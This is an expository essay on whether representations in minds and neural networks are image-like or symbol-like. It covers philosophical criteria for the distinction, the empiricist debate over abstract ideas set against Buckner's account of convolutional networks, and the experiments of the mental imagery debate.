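# Image-like and symbol-like representation in neural networks

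## What makes a representation image-like or symbol-like

Minds and computers both work with representations, which are inner states that stand for things such as a face, a route home, or the meaning of a sentence. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disputed what form these states take. One side likens them to pictures, and the other to sentences built from separate symbols that combine by rules. The strongest version of the sentence view, the language of thought hypothesis, holds that thinking itself uses an inner system of sentence-like symbols. From the 1970s, psychologists debated the question as it applied to mental images in people. The dispute has since extended to artificial neural networks, which are convenient to study because researchers can read every number inside them.

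*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) compares two representations of a sentence: a syntax tree, which divides the sentence into labelled phrases, and a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector looks nothing like symbols at first sight, yet networks that compute with vectors now lead in many fields that researchers used to model with symbols, including language. Either those fields never needed symbols, or the vectors have some symbol-like structure. To tell which, we need to know what would make a list of numbers symbol-like or image-like.

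### Networks, tokens and activations

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights (numbers adjusted during training), adds up the results and applies a simple function to the totals. An image network starts with the brightness of pixels. A language model starts with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. In a large language model, each activation contains thousands of numbers, and the model computes a new one for every token at every layer.

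Researchers already know a fair amount about what activations respond to. In vision models, according to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), early layers respond to edges and textures, and deeper layers to objects and scenes; in language models, some single units respond to places, some to expressions of time and some to syntactic structures. These findings concern what the activations represent and leave open whether the form of representation is image-like or symbol-like.

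If a layer computes only two numbers, each activation is a point on a plane. A direction is an arrow from the origin, such as (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along that arrow by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the activation (2, 1), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. For (4, −3) it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and for (−4, 3) it is also 0. If red inputs produced activations like the first and other inputs produced activations like the last two, (0.6, 0.8) would be a direction for red. Neither number alone would show this, because (4, −3) has a larger first number than the red activation and (−4, 3) has a larger second number.

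### Content and format

The content of a representation is what it is about, and its format is how its physical structure carries that content. In *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction*, Kozak (2021) describes format as a set of basic elements and the operations that apply to them. Format also differs from the material the representation is stored in, since a .jpg file has the same format on a floppy disk and on a CD.

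A representation's content does not determine its format, though people often infer the format from the content. The word "crimson" represents a colour without being coloured. A painting of a blindfolded woman with scales is an image, but it represents justice, which has no visual appearance. So a network might encode a great deal of information about colours, shapes and textures in a symbol-like format, and it might represent abstract subjects in a more image-like one.

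A representation's format matters because it makes some operations easy and others hard. Roman and Arabic numerals can represent the same quantities, but Kozak points out that calculating with large numbers is far more efficient with Arabic numerals.

### A grid and a phrase

In a three-by-three grid, each cell has one of four colours, and the top left cell is red. The phrase "red square, top left" conveys some of the same information as the grid, but the two differ in at least three ways.

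An image is perspectival, meaning that it presents a thing as it appears from a particular viewpoint. Rotating the grid a quarter-turn clockwise moves eight of its nine cells, but changes only one word in the phrase, from "left" to "right". The phrase also involves a viewpoint, since "top" and "left" make sense only for someone who faces the grid in a certain way. But those words can be removed, and "red square" is still a complete description, whereas a grid that shows a red square must put it somewhere. The philosopher Greenberg (2022) makes the same point about a cube in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*. A picture that presents something as a cube must also give it a direction, an apparent shape or a spread of edges, while a logical formula can state only that x is a cube.

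The cube also illustrates holism. A representation is holistic when one vehicle (the physical item that does the representing) carries several properties, none of which can be changed or removed alone. In the grid, one red cell carries colour, position, shape and size together. The phrase has a separate vehicle for each property, so an editor can delete "red" and keep "square, top left". The grid only partly fits the definition. A painter can turn the cell blue without changing its position, but she cannot remove the colour and keep the position, because an unpainted cell still has the colour of the paper.

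Image-like and symbol-like representations also differ in specificity, since a grid must give every cell a colour but a phrase can leave some colours unspecified. With four colours and nine cells there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible grids, each depicting exactly one arrangement. A phrase that specifies only a red top left corner fits 4⁸ = 65,536 arrangements, and "a red square somewhere" fits 242,461. Kozak, following the logician Gottlob Frege, goes further and argues that a portrait of John with blond hair does not express that his hair is not red, because "not red" also allows black, brown and green. In another of Kozak's examples, a mental picture of someone who is an artist, a beekeeper and a chemist fits both "some artists are chemists" and "all artists are chemists", though only the first follows from the premises.

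These contrasts usually occur together, so it is natural to speak of an image-like (or iconic) format and a symbol-like (or discursive) one, but one can occur without another. Euler diagrams, which use overlapping circles to stand for sets, have no viewpoint but are holistic. As Greenberg observes, nobody can draw two sets as overlapping without also showing whether the overlap is complete or partial, while a sentence can leave that undecided. He finds a similar difference among diagrams of time. An event added to a timeline gets a place relative to every other event on it, whereas an event added to a chart of boxes and arrows can have just one arrow to one neighbour, which leaves its relation to the rest open.

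### Cutting up pictures and sentences

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a test called the Picture Principle, which holds that however you cut up a picture, every piece represents part of what the whole represents. The grid passes this test. For example, a row of three cells, an L-shape of four, and even the left half of the red cell each depict part of the scene.

Unlike images, sentences have what Fodor called a canonical decomposition, which means that only certain parts count as constituents. In Kozak's example, "John loves Mary" divides into "John loves" and "Mary", but "John … Mary" is not a unit of meaning. Constituents make sentences compositional, in that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The same constituents in another arrangement give "Mary loves John".

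The claim that pictures have no privileged parts is open to challenge. *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (2023), a commentary on Kozak's later work, cuts an arbitrary slice from Philippe de Champaigne's portrait of Saint Augustine and agrees with Kozak that the slice no longer represents anything. On their view, pictures do have privileged parts. Lande, in *Mental structures*, looks for such parts in perception. When someone sees the shape of a mountain ridge, the perceptual state may have a representation of each peak and each saddle as constituents. Such claims are much more specific than the claim that perception is "iconic" or "sentential", and probably more useful. If perception has constituents, finding constituents in a system is not enough to show that the system is sentence-like. One also has to know which constituents they are and how they combine.

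With activations the difficulty starts even earlier, because it is unclear what counts as a part. One could divide the list of numbers, separating the first thousand from the rest, or divide the activation along directions. In the two-number example, dividing the list separates the 2 from the 1, and neither number tracks red, but measuring along the direction (0.6, 0.8) does isolate it. There are endlessly many ways to divide a vector, so Fodor's principle can't be applied to one until someone has argued for one way of dividing it over the others.

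### Why discreteness and similarity leave the question open

Kozak shows that the distinction between analog and digital is a poor substitute for the one between image-like and symbol-like. In a digital system, every mark belongs definitely to one type or another, so discrete symbols would count as digital and smoothly varying pictures as analog. But a computer can represent a patch of colour, a standard example of something continuous, as three discrete numbers for red, green and blue. A film also uses discrete frames to depict continuous events.

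Greenberg gives a cleaner example, in which a dial with five positions shows how many gallons of water are in a tank, from none to four. In one system, 0° means no water and each further 45° means one more gallon. In another, the same positions and volumes are paired at random, so that 90° means none, 180° means one, 45° two, 135° three and 0° four. Both systems are discrete and use the same signs and contents, but only in the first can someone who has learned two readings work out a third. Greenberg counts the first as iconic and the second as symbolic. He does accept that all symbolic systems are digital, because they need a separate entry for each basic sign and a finite mind can store only finitely many entries. But a digital system need not be symbolic, as digital photographs show. A computer stores each number in a neural network's activations to a limited precision, so strictly speaking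 every activation is digital, but we can't infer from this whether it is symbol-like.

Similarity is another unreliable test of whether a representation is image-like. A red cell resembles a red thing by being red. Activations are not red, but the similarities among them can still match the similarities among the things they represent. This is called second-order isomorphism, and it doesn't require any individual representation to resemble what it represents. Suppose a network represents red as (1, 0), orange as (0.8, 0.6) and green as (−1, 0). For vectors of length 1, a larger dot product means a closer match. The dot product of red and orange is 0.8, and that of orange and green is −0.8, so orange is closer to red than to green, as it is in human vision.

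Second-order isomorphism is not unique to images, because a system of descriptions can have it too. "Red square, top left" shares three of its four words with "red circle, top left" and none with "blue circle, bottom right", so if we measure similarity by counting shared words, the similarities among the descriptions match those among the scenes quite well. Second-order isomorphism therefore shows that the structure of a set of representations fits its subject, but not whether each representation has separate parts.

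### Rival criteria, and a possible third kind

Greenberg's survey of the literature lists many ways to distinguish iconic (image-like) representations from symbolic ones, including spatial isomorphism, holism, the relation of parts to wholes, digital or hierarchical structure, and convention. He finds little agreement on which is best and argues that nearly all of them exclude cases they should cover. Isomorphism, a match of structure between sign and thing, suits Euler diagrams but has trouble with perspective drawing, which reduces three dimensions to two. In some kinds of projection, the distortions matter as much to the content as the structure that is preserved. Holism excludes the water dial, which has no parts to bind together. Convention fails because many diagrams are both conventional and iconic, while symbols in the mind, if there are any, need no convention.

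Another criterion comes from the philosopher Flint Schier. As *Picturing and Poe's Ligeia* (2011) quotes him, a system is iconic if a person who has interpreted any one member of it can go on to interpret any other, provided that she can recognise the object. Someone who understands a picture of a dog can understand a picture of a candle without further instruction. This criterion distinguishes the two dials well, but it is harder to apply to complex signs, because speakers also understand sentences that are new to them.

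Greenberg's own proposal is to classify representations by the rule that maps sign to content. The orderly dial's rule has one clause, which divides the angle by 45 to get the gallons. The random dial's rule has five clauses, each pairing one angle with one volume. Iconic rules are uniform and use the form of the sign, whereas symbolic rules are itemised and don't depend on that form. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a single representation can mix them. A seating chart, for example, uses names, which are symbols, but arranges them iconically, in the same layout as the people in the room. If activations also combined itemised components with a picture-like arrangement, it would be wrong to call them simply image-like or symbol-like.

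Some philosophers have suspected that representations in neural networks are neither image-like nor symbol-like. The background is the distinction between local and distributed representation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* defines it, a pattern of activity across many units carries the information, and each unit contributes to many different representations. *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990) describes the disagreement that followed. Many researchers assumed that distribution was a detail of implementation, so symbols could be stored as distributed patterns. Others saw a fundamental difference between distributed and symbolic representation, which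 is the paper's view, as its title indicates.

The philosopher John Haugeland distinguished kinds of representation by their content. According to Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, he began with two familiar kinds, logical (language-like) and iconic (image-like), and ultimately wanted to know whether distributed representation was a third. He rejected the usual view that a sentence and a picture can share a content and differ only in how they carry it. "The Earth is round" identifies an object and a property, whereas a silhouette of the Earth against a bright sky presents a pattern of light and dark from some perspective. The silhouette also rules out a transparent Earth, which the sentence allows. A photograph of a written description represents marks on paper, not what the description is about, though a reader may recover the description from it.

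How far this threatens the separation of content from format depends on what one means by content. A commenter on Roth's post noted that a picture and a sentence can share content if content is just the object referred to, but Haugeland meant the object as the representation presents it to be. If kinds of representation differ in what they can represent, as he argued, then a map of which units store which items will not identify the third kind, distributed representation. *Distributed vs. local representation* cites him for the idea that its essence may lie in some other property entirely. A representation can also be spread across many units and still be a symbol. If one pattern across a thousand units always stood for red, whatever else was present, and combined by rules with patterns for other things, it would function as a word does.

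### Four tests for activations

Behaviour alone cannot show which of these possibilities is correct. People often reason as if they were following a symbolic system, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this may be because the system correctly describes the problem they are solving, while the mechanism that solves it only approximates the system and is closer to a neural network. We therefore also need evidence from the activations, and the contrasts above suggest what to look for.

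Researchers can test whether a representation is perspectival by showing a vision network the same cup from ten angles, or by giving a language model two descriptions of the same room, one from the door and one from the window. If everything in the activation that concerns the cup changes with the angle, the representation is perspectival. If one component stays fixed while another changes with the angle, the network represents viewpoint as a separate item of content, much as the phrase did with the word "left".

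Separability tests for holism, which here means representing colour together with shape and position. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along the red direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting that component, (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the red direction is 0. If shape and position can still be read from the remainder, the network represented colour separately; otherwise it represented them together. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and therefore so many possible directions that a researcher who tries enough of them may well find one that separates almost anything on the inputs she chose.

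Advocates of symbolic representation care most about the recombination test. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that John is happy and that Mary is sad must also be able to think that Mary is happy and John is sad. To test activations this way, a researcher takes the component for red from one input, combines it with the component for circle from another, and checks whether the result works as a red circle. Passing this test is not enough to show that a representation is symbolic. Kozak reports an objection from the philosopher Mohan Matthen that anyone who can imagine a blue circle and a red square can also imagine a red circle and a blue square, and the grid too accepts any colour in any cell. Kozak answers that the recombination must rest on compositional structure, in which the same constituents recur and rules govern how they fit together. A harder version of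 the test therefore requires binding, a record of which item goes with which role or property. A network that only added its vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary" would fail this version, because the total would be the same for "Mary loves John".

The last consideration is whether the network itself uses the information. A researcher may recover colour from an activation, much as a reader recovers a description from a photograph of a page, but that information may play no part in what the network does next. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as predicted. If replacing the component for red with the one for blue changes the answer from "red" to "blue" and leaves the answers about shape and position alone, the component serves as the network's representation of colour. If the output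 stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information in a second place.

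## Whether images can yield general concepts

The word "triangle" applies to every triangle, but any triangle that someone draws has sides of particular lengths. If thinking starts from images supplied by the senses, a theory of thought has to explain how people get from images of particular triangles to a concept that covers them all. British philosophers argued about this in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and neural networks that learn to classify photographs have revived the argument.

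### Locke's triangle and Berkeley's objection

Locke (1690), in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, explained general ideas by subtraction. A child begins with ideas of her nurse and her mother, which are like pictures and represent only those two people. Later she notices that many other things resemble them. She takes her ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane, leaves out whatever is peculiar to each, and attaches the word "man" to what they share. Leaving out the human shape and some other properties gives "animal", and then leaving out sensation and movement gives "living thing". On this account, a more general idea is always part of the less general ones under it.

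Locke's best-known example is hard to explain by subtraction. He wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither oblique nor right-angled, neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". Subtraction would account for "none", since an idea with the angles left out would not specify any, but not for "all", which suggests an idea that combines several incompatible triangles. Locke called this idea imperfect and said that it cannot exist. He used it to show that general ideas take effort to form and come later than particular ones.

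Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), asked readers to search their minds for a general idea of a triangle, one that is equilateral, isosceles and scalene all at once and yet none of these. He expected them to find none, because any triangle they imagine will have particular angles. This is holism applied to mental images, because nobody can remove the lengths of an imagined triangle's sides and keep the triangle. He also found it hard to believe that two children must first put together countless inconsistencies before they can talk about their toys.

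Whether the objection defeats Locke depends on what "leaving out" means. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, describe two readings. On the first, the mind builds a new idea without the omitted details. On the second, it keeps the full idea and attends to only some of its features. *Locke and Reid on Abstraction* (1986) also defends a reading other than Berkeley's, on which Locke's view of generality is strikingly similar to Berkeley's own.

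Berkeley accepted that there are general ideas and denied only that they are abstract. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half draws one black line an inch long, and that line stands for all lines. To explain how a result proved on one figure can hold for others, Berkeley gave the example of a proof, carried out on an isosceles right-angled triangle, that the three angles add up to two right angles. The diagram includes the right angle and the equal sides, but neither is mentioned in the proof, so it also holds for triangles that lack them.

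The same diagram could illustrate Pythagoras's theorem, whose proof does use the right angle and which holds only for right-angled triangles. How far a result extends therefore depends on which properties its proof uses, not on the drawing, and a proof is a series of statements. Berkeley later added that a person may consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. But someone who can do that can already pick out what all triangles share, so Berkeley concedes most of what Locke wanted abstraction to explain.

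### Hume's habit and Kant's rule

In *Of abstract ideas*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume praised Berkeley's view as one of the most valuable recent discoveries and tried to explain the mechanism behind it. He began with three arguments that every idea is definite in all its details. First, the length of a line is not separate from the line, so the mind cannot remove one and keep the other. Second, ideas are copies of sense impressions, which always have definite degrees. Third, a triangle with no definite proportions cannot exist, so nobody can form an idea of one.

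The last argument is the weakest, because it assumes that a representation must be as definite as the thing it represents. This assumption is plausible for images, but a phrase can leave details open, as the comparison with the coloured grid showed.

If every image is definite, its generality has to come from how the mind uses it. Hume thought that hearing the word "triangle" brings one particular triangle to mind, along with a habit, formed by earlier uses of the word, of recalling other triangles when they are needed. Suppose an equilateral triangle comes to mind and someone claims that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. The claim is true of the image, but scalene and isosceles triangles immediately come to mind and show that it is false. Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, describes this as an exemplar theory, in which particular examples take the place of a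 general idea, and notes that some cognitive scientists still defend a version of it.

Hume used the same mechanism to explain how people can think about shape apart from colour. A person who sees a white marble globe sees both together, and the mind cannot separate them. But after seeing a black marble globe and a white marble cube, the person notices that the white globe resembles the first in shape and the second in colour. The person can then consider the white globe's shape alone by thinking of it while keeping the black globe in mind. This comparison distinguishes shape from colour without dividing the image. Hume gave analogies for the habit that guides such comparisons, such as the way one word can bring back a whole memorised verse, but said that its ultimate causes are impossible to explain.

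Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that no image of a triangle could match the concept, because an image is always of one sort of triangle and the concept covers every sort. He connected the concept to images through a schema, a rule that the imagination follows in constructing them. For triangles, the rule might be to choose any three points that do not lie on one line and join them with straight lines. This rule can produce every triangle and nothing else, and unlike an image, it has no angles of its own. Kant thought that the concept of a dog also involves a rule, one for outlining a certain four-footed animal, but nobody has managed to write that rule down. On Kant's account, images illustrate concepts, but the rules that make concepts general are not images. Such a rule need not be an inner sentence either, since a person can follow a drawing procedure without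 being able to state it.

### What a picture leaves undecided

Hume observed that one image, of an equilateral triangle an inch high, can accompany five different terms: "figure", "rectilinear figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle". He meant the example to show that the habit attached to each word protects the thinker from mistakes. But it also supports an argument against image theories of thought. If someone thinks "that is a triangle" and then "that is a regular figure" with the same image in mind, the image cannot be what makes the thoughts different. Ludwig Wittgenstein later gave the example of a picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick, which would look the same if he were sliding down backwards. Adding detail does not solve the problem, because the picture then fits further descriptions as well.

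Kozak's portrait of blond John and his picture of the artist beekeeper showed that logical words raise a separate difficulty. Matthen, in *Comments on Gauker's Word and Image*, defends images as a source of concepts but agrees that there are no images of negations, disjunctions or quantified statements such as "all gold is yellow". A sign with a red bar across a cigarette conveys a negation, but only because the bar works as a symbol. Matthen calls such combinations mixed images and asks why they could not define a concept. He also grants that a picture on its own asserts nothing. A Venetian portrait presents a certain look, which becomes a claim about someone only with a caption or a memory. In perception, he thinks, a wordless feeling that the scene is here and now has the same effect as a caption.

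Some thoughts seem to need no image. *Reply to Commentaries on Thinking in Images* gives the example of the thought that three is the square root of nine. These arguments make it very unlikely that thought consists only of images, but they leave open whether images could supply the general terms, such as "dog" and "green", that logical words combine.

### Gauker's case against abstraction

In *Words and Images*, the philosopher Gauker (2011) argues that images cannot yield general concepts. He defines concepts as the building blocks of judgments, which classify things into kinds. He holds that much human thinking uses images without concepts, and that conceptual thought begins only with spoken language. Matthen distinguishes two claims in Gauker's argument. The weaker claim is that dogs vary so much in shape, size and colour that no finite set of appearances defines "dog". The stronger claim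 is that perception alone cannot yield even "green", which does have a standard appearance.

Against Locke, Gauker asks how much the mind should leave out, and why it would look for what Peter, James, Mary and Jane have in common rather than what the first three share but Jane lacks. Laurence and Margolis make a similar point about a learner who is supposed to get the idea of white from seeing snowballs. If she already sees each snowball as white, cold and round, she has the general representation that abstraction was meant to produce. If she represents the snowballs only as "this" and "that", she has no basis for grouping them. And if she represents only the particular whiteness of each one, she must notice that they are alike in whiteness, which again requires the idea of white.

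Laurence and Margolis conclude that some general representations are probably innate, though they offer this as the best explanation, not a proof. *How Do Ideas Become General* proposes instead that the mind forms structured general ideas from representations of particulars, with help from top-down effects in perception.

Matthen's reply to Gauker follows Hume. Someone waiting for a repair at ten o'clock may imagine John arriving, but be satisfied if Mary comes at ten and dissatisfied if John comes at half past. The image is of John, but it is general in use because the person waiting is indifferent to who comes. Similarly, Matthen's dog may have pictured lamb when asking for food and been just as happy with beef. Matthen says he does not know why a mind becomes indifferent to some differences and not to others.

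Gauker also rejects a more recent proposal, from Paul Churchland and Peter Gärdenfors, that concepts are regions of a similarity space. Each dimension of such a space measures one way things can differ, each perceived thing is a point, and similar things are close together. In *A critique of the similarity space theory of concepts* (2007), Gauker argues that a region cannot be a component of a judgment, although the space may be a good model of representation without concepts. In his book, he also argues that a concept needs a fixed boundary. A squirrel deciding whether a branch is close enough to jump to draws a boundary in its space, but that boundary moves with the squirrel's needs and condition. Gauker thinks that only the need to decide whether to use a word gives a mind reason to draw a fixed one.

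He does explain how a speaker could decide this with images alone, using what he calls the Betweenness Rule. Suppose, in a simplified one-dimensional version, that a learner heard "That's a dog" in scenes at positions 2, 4 and 5, and "That's not a dog" at 0, 1, 8 and 9. A new scene at 3 lies between its two nearest neighbours in the dog group, 2 and 4, but not between its two nearest in the other group, 0 and 1, so the learner says "That's a dog". A scene at 8.5 lies between its two nearest neighbours in the other group, 8 and 9, but not between its two nearest in the dog group, 4 and 5, so she does not say it.

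In his review of *Words and Images*, Briscoe (2014) doubts that stable boundaries require words. Whether a squirrel eats or stores an object may depend on how closely the object resembles acorns the squirrel remembers, and a bowerbird may dance only for what looks like a female of its species. In another review of the book, Machery cites categorical perception, in which people judge two speech sounds from opposite sides of a boundary to be more different than two equally distant sounds from the same side. He also complains that Gauker criticises other theories for failing to explain how people acquire concepts, but does not explain how people acquire the dispositions that the rule describes.

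Matthen himself offers colour as a counterexample, since the English word "green" corresponds quite closely to one roughly convex region of colour space. He adds that someone who tastes a lemon could invent a word for exactly that taste and then apply it, rightly or wrongly, to other things.

These objections seriously weaken the stronger claim, because they suggest that perception sorts things into stable classes without help from language. But Gauker can reply that sorting things is not the same as making judgments about them. He makes this complaint about the psychologist Susan Carey's account of infant minds in his commentary *Concepts are not icons* (2011). Carey suggests that infants' core representations are iconic, yet she includes among them concepts such as object and agency, which thinkers use as predicates. In *Words, Images and Concepts* (2015), from the same symposium in the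 journal *Analysis* as Matthen's comments, Weiskopf argues that human causal reasoning points to an abstract inner code that consists of neither images nor words.

### Concepts made from stored perceptions

Some psychologists and philosophers still side with the empiricists. *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* defines concept empiricism as the view that all concepts are copies of perceptual representations, or combinations of such copies. On the rival amodal view, concepts belong to a separate, usually language-like system. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds that thinking about a category means running a simulation that partly recreates the experience of being with its members.

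The philosopher Jesse Prinz developed a related view in *Furnishing the Mind*. Cain (2012), in *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts*, counts it among the most significant recent additions to the field. A proxytype is a representation derived from perception that the mind calls up from long-term memory to stand in for a category. To think about dogs, a person might call up a husky pulling a sledge when the setting is the Arctic, and a poodle on another occasion. This is close to Hume's account, in which one representation is in use and a larger store is in reserve. Because the representation varies, it is harder to say what stays the same when a person uses one concept twice, or how two concepts combine into a third. *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* argues that the view has serious trouble meeting the usual requirements on a theory of concepts.

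In *Concept Empiricism* (2007), Machery argues that the experiments empiricists cite do not favour either empiricism or amodal theories. People in these experiments seem to use perceptual imagery while performing conceptual tasks, but they would also form images when images help if amodal theories were true. He adds that findings about some concepts do not establish a claim about all concepts, and suggests that rough estimates of number, which people can make for things they see or hear, may well be amodal.

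On a mixed view, the image can be particular because the concepts provide the generality. According to *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, concepts combine by predication in working memory, and the result calls up other information and organises it into an imagined scenario. "The dog is on the sofa" might then produce an image of one particular dog on one particular sofa.

### Buckner's transformational abstraction

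The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that deep convolutional neural networks, which are image classifiers with many layers, show how abstraction from images could work. A convolutional layer applies the same small detectors at every position in the image, and a pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Repeating these steps produces what Buckner calls transformational abstraction, in which each stage converts the image into a form less affected by "nuisance variation", meaning differences such as position or lighting that do not matter to the category. If Buckner is right, a network can start from pictures of particular triangles and form a representation that isn't tied to any one of them, which Berkeley said he could not find in his mind.

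A small example shows how this works. In the drawing below, each inked square counts as 1 and each blank square as 0.

```
...#...
..#.#..
.#...#.
#######
```

A detector for rising edges takes a two-by-two block of squares, adds the bottom-left and top-right squares, and subtracts the other two. A rising stroke scores 1 + 1 = 2, a solid block scores 0, and a falling stroke scores −2. The detector for falling edges has the opposite signs. The detector for horizontal edges adds the two bottom squares and subtracts the two top ones. The network applies each detector at every position and keeps only its highest score. The triangle's left side scores 2 on the rising detector, its right side scores 2 on the falling detector, and its base scores 2 on the horizontal detector, so the output is (2, 2, 2). If the triangle moves elsewhere on a larger blank grid, the highest-scoring blocks move with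 it and the output stays the same.

| Figure on a blank background | Rising | Falling | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triangle above | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same triangle, moved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A larger triangle with the same slopes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A capital A with the same slopes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three separate strokes that do not touch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A right-angled triangle with an upright left side and a falling long side | 1 | 2 | 2 |

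The first three rows support Buckner. The output is a list of numbers as definite as any image, but it omits the triangle's position and size. Hume thought an idea had to include all such details. However, the output is no longer an image by the standards of Fodor's Picture Principle, because its first number indicates that there is a rising edge somewhere and does not depict any region of the drawing. The example therefore answers Berkeley by turning an image into something else, and does not refute his claim about images themselves.

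The last three rows show that tolerance to variation is not the same as generality. The output is the same for a triangle, a letter and three loose strokes, but different for another kind of triangle. This is partly because the example takes the maximum over the whole drawing. Real networks pool over small neighbourhoods, so later layers can still detect arrangements, such as a rising edge to the left of a falling one. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has long criticised pooling because it discards the precise positions of parts, which matter for recognising the whole.

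Gauker's question about Jane applies here too, because a network needs some way to tell which differences to ignore. An ordinary classifier learns this from labels. Researchers label two photographs as dogs, and training adjusts the weights until the network responds to both in the same way. This is close to Gauker's own view that words set the boundaries of concepts. Networks can also learn without labels, for example by treating cropped or recoloured copies of a photograph as equivalent, but then the researchers have decided in advance that cropping and colour do not matter.

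The circularity that Laurence and Margolis describe is less of a problem. A rising-edge detector is already general, since it responds to any rising edge, but a network can learn its detectors from examples, starting from random weights. The use of the same detector everywhere is built in by the designers rather than learned, and much of the tolerance to position depends on it.

A network that classifies well may still ignore differences that matter to the concept. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually answered by shape. Standard convolutional networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs mostly answered by texture, and classified the cat as an elephant. Training on images with varied textures made the networks rely more on shape, so the preference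 for texture is not inherent to convolutional networks. High accuracy on ordinary photographs is nevertheless weak evidence that a network has learned what people mean by "cat".

Responding to many things in the same way also differs from representing them as a class in reasoning. A smoke alarm gives the same signal for every fire, but it has no general thought about fires. When a scalene triangle came to mind, Hume's thinker could reject the claim that all triangles have equal angles. The output (2, 2, 2) alone provides no such counterexample, because it no longer contains the details of any particular triangle.

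Buckner holds that abstraction has to work in both directions, so a system must also be able to go from the general representation back to particular examples. Networks that generate images do something like this, and could be used to produce possible counterexamples. But the system would still need to represent the claim about all triangles and recognise that a scalene one refutes it, and neither pooling nor image generation explains how. Matthen asks only for indifference within a class, so by his standard a network that treats differently placed triangles the same way already has some generality. Gauker would want the network to use its representation of triangles as a predicate in a judgment.

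## Experiments on imagery and perception in people

Berkeley could only ask readers to look for a general triangle in their own minds. In the 1970s psychologists began to time people as they worked with mental images, hoping the times would reveal the images' format. The imagery debate that followed was mainly between the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn, who held that mental images represent things the way pictures do, and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that they consist of the same kind of symbols as the rest of thought.

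### Rotation and scanning

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Shepard and Metzler showed eight people 1,600 pairs of line drawings each and asked whether the two drawings in each pair showed the same object. Each object was made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object at orientations up to 180 degrees apart, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image. Correct "same" answers took about one second when the orientations matched, and the time rose linearly to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. It was as if people mentally rotated one object at roughly 60 degrees a second until it lined up with the other.

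People took no longer to mentally rotate an object in depth than to rotate it in the plane of the page. Rotation in depth brings hidden faces into view, which rotating a flat drawing cannot do. So if people were using images, the images were of solid objects.

Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) studied how people scan mental images. Participants memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a tree, until they could redraw it accurately. With the map out of sight, they pictured it and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of a second, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived. Across the 21 pairs of landmarks, the average response time rose almost linearly with the distance between the two landmarks (a correlation of 0.97). When the researchers asked only whether the second landmark was on the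 map, without asking participants to scan to it, distance no longer affected response time.

Kosslyn explained these results by comparing a mental image to a display on a computer screen. Each part of the display represents part of the scene, and distances across it represent distances in the scene. The display did not have to be a literal picture in the head, because a computer can treat numbers stored in scattered places as neighbours in a grid. On this theory, scanning between points that are farther apart takes longer because more of the image lies between them. A list of statements does not explain the extra time, since "the hut is 12 cm from the well" is as quick to look up as "the hut is 4 cm from the well".

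### Pylyshyn's objection from tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn replied that the times reflect what people know about seeing. Everyone knows that a speck needs longer to cross a longer distance, so people told to imagine its flight make a longer flight take more time. He called this knowledge tacit because people may be unaware of using it. In the same way, someone who imagines a sugar cube dissolving will make it take a while because they know that sugar takes time to dissolve, not because of any property of the mental image.

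If the scanning times came from the medium that holds the image, they should not depend on what people were imagining. Pylyshyn described an experiment in which participants pictured a map where one light went out at the same instant that another came on elsewhere. The time they took no longer depended on the distance between the lights. Kosslyn could accept this result, because in his account an image can be redrawn as well as scanned. But it shows that the effect of distance depends partly on what the participant is trying to do.

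A related worry was that participants picked up what the experimenters wanted, and Intons-Peterson (1983) found that experimenters' expectations could change the results of imagery experiments. Jolicoeur and Kosslyn (1985) therefore gave experimenters false expectations about scanning, and scanning times still rose with distance. Finke and Pinker (1982) avoided mentioning images. They showed people four dots, removed them, and then showed an arrow. People took longer to decide whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been when that place was farther from the arrow. They seem to have had no reason to deliberately simulate a slow scan in a task that asked for a fast answer. However, Pylyshyn could still argue that they remembered the dots as places in the visible space in front of them, so that the distances were on the screen and not in an inner picture.

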